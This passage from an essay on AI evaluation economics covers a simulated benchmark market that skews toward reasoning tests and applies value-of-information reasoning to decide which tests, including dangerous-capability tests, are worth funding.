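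The main limitation in explaining what gets tested is that the simulated funders pay developers, not the people who build benchmarks. In the main experiment, nine benchmarks join the original four in a fixed order, whatever the funders do. Dave and colleagues also wrote the mismatch between tests and needs into the starting conditions. The simulation can therefore be used to explore the effects of such a skew, but not its causes. Averaged over the 13 benchmarks, reasoning has a weight of about 0.26, compared with 0.18 in consumers' initial needs, while communication has 0.17, compared with 0.27. The representation ratio, which is benchmark weight divided by need, is about 1.4 for reasoning and 0.6 for communication.

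One variation comes closer by making the evaluator a company that collects money from funders, charges developers for extra attempts, and publishes the best one. In two runs with language models as actors, the gap between scores and consumers' satisfaction widened slightly. The market became less concentrated in those runs but more concentrated on average in 30 rule-based runs, and neither result is firm. The paper also outlines a study, which it doesn't report running, of developers who sponsor a benchmark and learn about it before their competitors, as OpenAI could with FrontierMath.

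Dave and colleagues assume that money responds to scores. They say this assumption has no direct empirical support and that the simulation does not predict any real market. Neither the simulation nor the capture model is evidence about how actual funders behave, but both are useful for identifying what to look for, such as whether a sponsor's strengths appear unusually often in the benchmarks it pays for.

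### Proportional testing and useful testing

Calling the skew a mistake also requires a standard. One option is proportional coverage, a representation ratio of 1 for every subject. This standard is simple, but it doesn't account for what people would do with the results. A thousand tests of a common task are of little use if everybody already knows that the models can do it.

A better standard starts from decisions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises test builders to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they develop it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how a rational decision-maker would then proceed: list the possible actions and their consequences, put a value on each consequence, estimate how likely it is under each action, and choose the action with the best expected result. A test is valuable if it might lead to a different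 choice:

value of a test = chance that the result changes a decision × average benefit of the change

Statisticians call this the value of information. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies it to companies considering AI trials. The paper distinguishes the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit, from the value of what a particular trial could reveal. If a company runs an AI system in the background and counts its errors but doesn't measure its benefits, the trial has no value as evidence about those benefits. It may still be worth running to learn about risks.

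Tests with predictable results also have little value. *One Capability or Many?* finds that models' rankings on different benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. A buyer who knows a model's academic scores can therefore often guess its rough rank on tests of paid work, so the shortage of economic scores may matter less than it seems.

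But rankings can hide differences that matter to a decision. The four models in AfroBench's comparison rank in the same order in English and in African languages, though the gaps between them are much wider in the African languages. A clinic that knew only the ranking could therefore still choose badly.

### When a rare danger deserves more testing

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model could help criminals carry out a major cyberattack. If the model has this ability and the developer releases it without a safeguard, there is a 1% chance of an attack that causes $10 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $100 million. A $5 million safeguard would prevent this loss. The developer counts harm to the public as its own loss. Without a test, it compares the $5 million with an expected loss of $2 million (2% of $100 million) and leaves the safeguard out.

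Now suppose a test would detect the ability 95% of the time and never raise a false alarm. It would have a 1.9% chance of changing the decision, and when it did, it would save $95 million after the cost of the safeguard. The test is therefore worth about $1.8 million.

The developer also suspects a common but minor fault. There is a 50% chance that the model often misreads dates, which would waste $1 million of users' time. A fix would cost $600,000, more than the expected loss of $500,000, so the developer wouldn't make it without a test. A perfect test would find the fault half the time and save $400,000 when it did, so it is worth $200,000, about a ninth as much as the test for the rare danger.

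But once the model has passed the first cyberattack test, the chance that it has the ability anyway is about 0.1%, so even a perfect second test would be worth only about $97,000.

| Test | Chance it changes the decision | Benefit if it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test for the cyberattack ability | 1.9% | $95 million | $1.8 million |
| Test for misread dates | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
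| Second test for the cyberattack ability | 0.1% | $95 million | $97,000 |

A second test would be worth even less if it used similar tasks and missed the same things as the first. The value of both tests also depends on what the developer already plans to do. If the law required the safeguard regardless of the result, even the first test would be worth nothing for this decision.

Given these numbers, safety funders can still have reason to fund more than one hacking benchmark, because a new and more capable model brings a new risk, and an old test may be too easy to detect it. But further similar tests of the same model are much harder to justify than the first.

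If the initial chance of the dangerous ability were 0.2% instead of 2%, the first test would be worth about $180,000, slightly less than the test for misread dates. People who calculate correctly can therefore still disagree about whether heavy testing of severe risks is sensible or wasteful, depending on how plausible they find the danger.

The claim that a better alternative was feasible is easiest to defend for cheap tests that already exist. Running AfroBench on four commercial models would cost about $10,000 at the price its creators paid. Suppose the results led 200 clinics to choose a better model, and each gained $500. The test would be worth $100,000 to the clinics together, but no single clinic would have reason to pay for it. A developer that considers only its own decisions could also reasonably skip the test, even though the clinics would be worse off without it.
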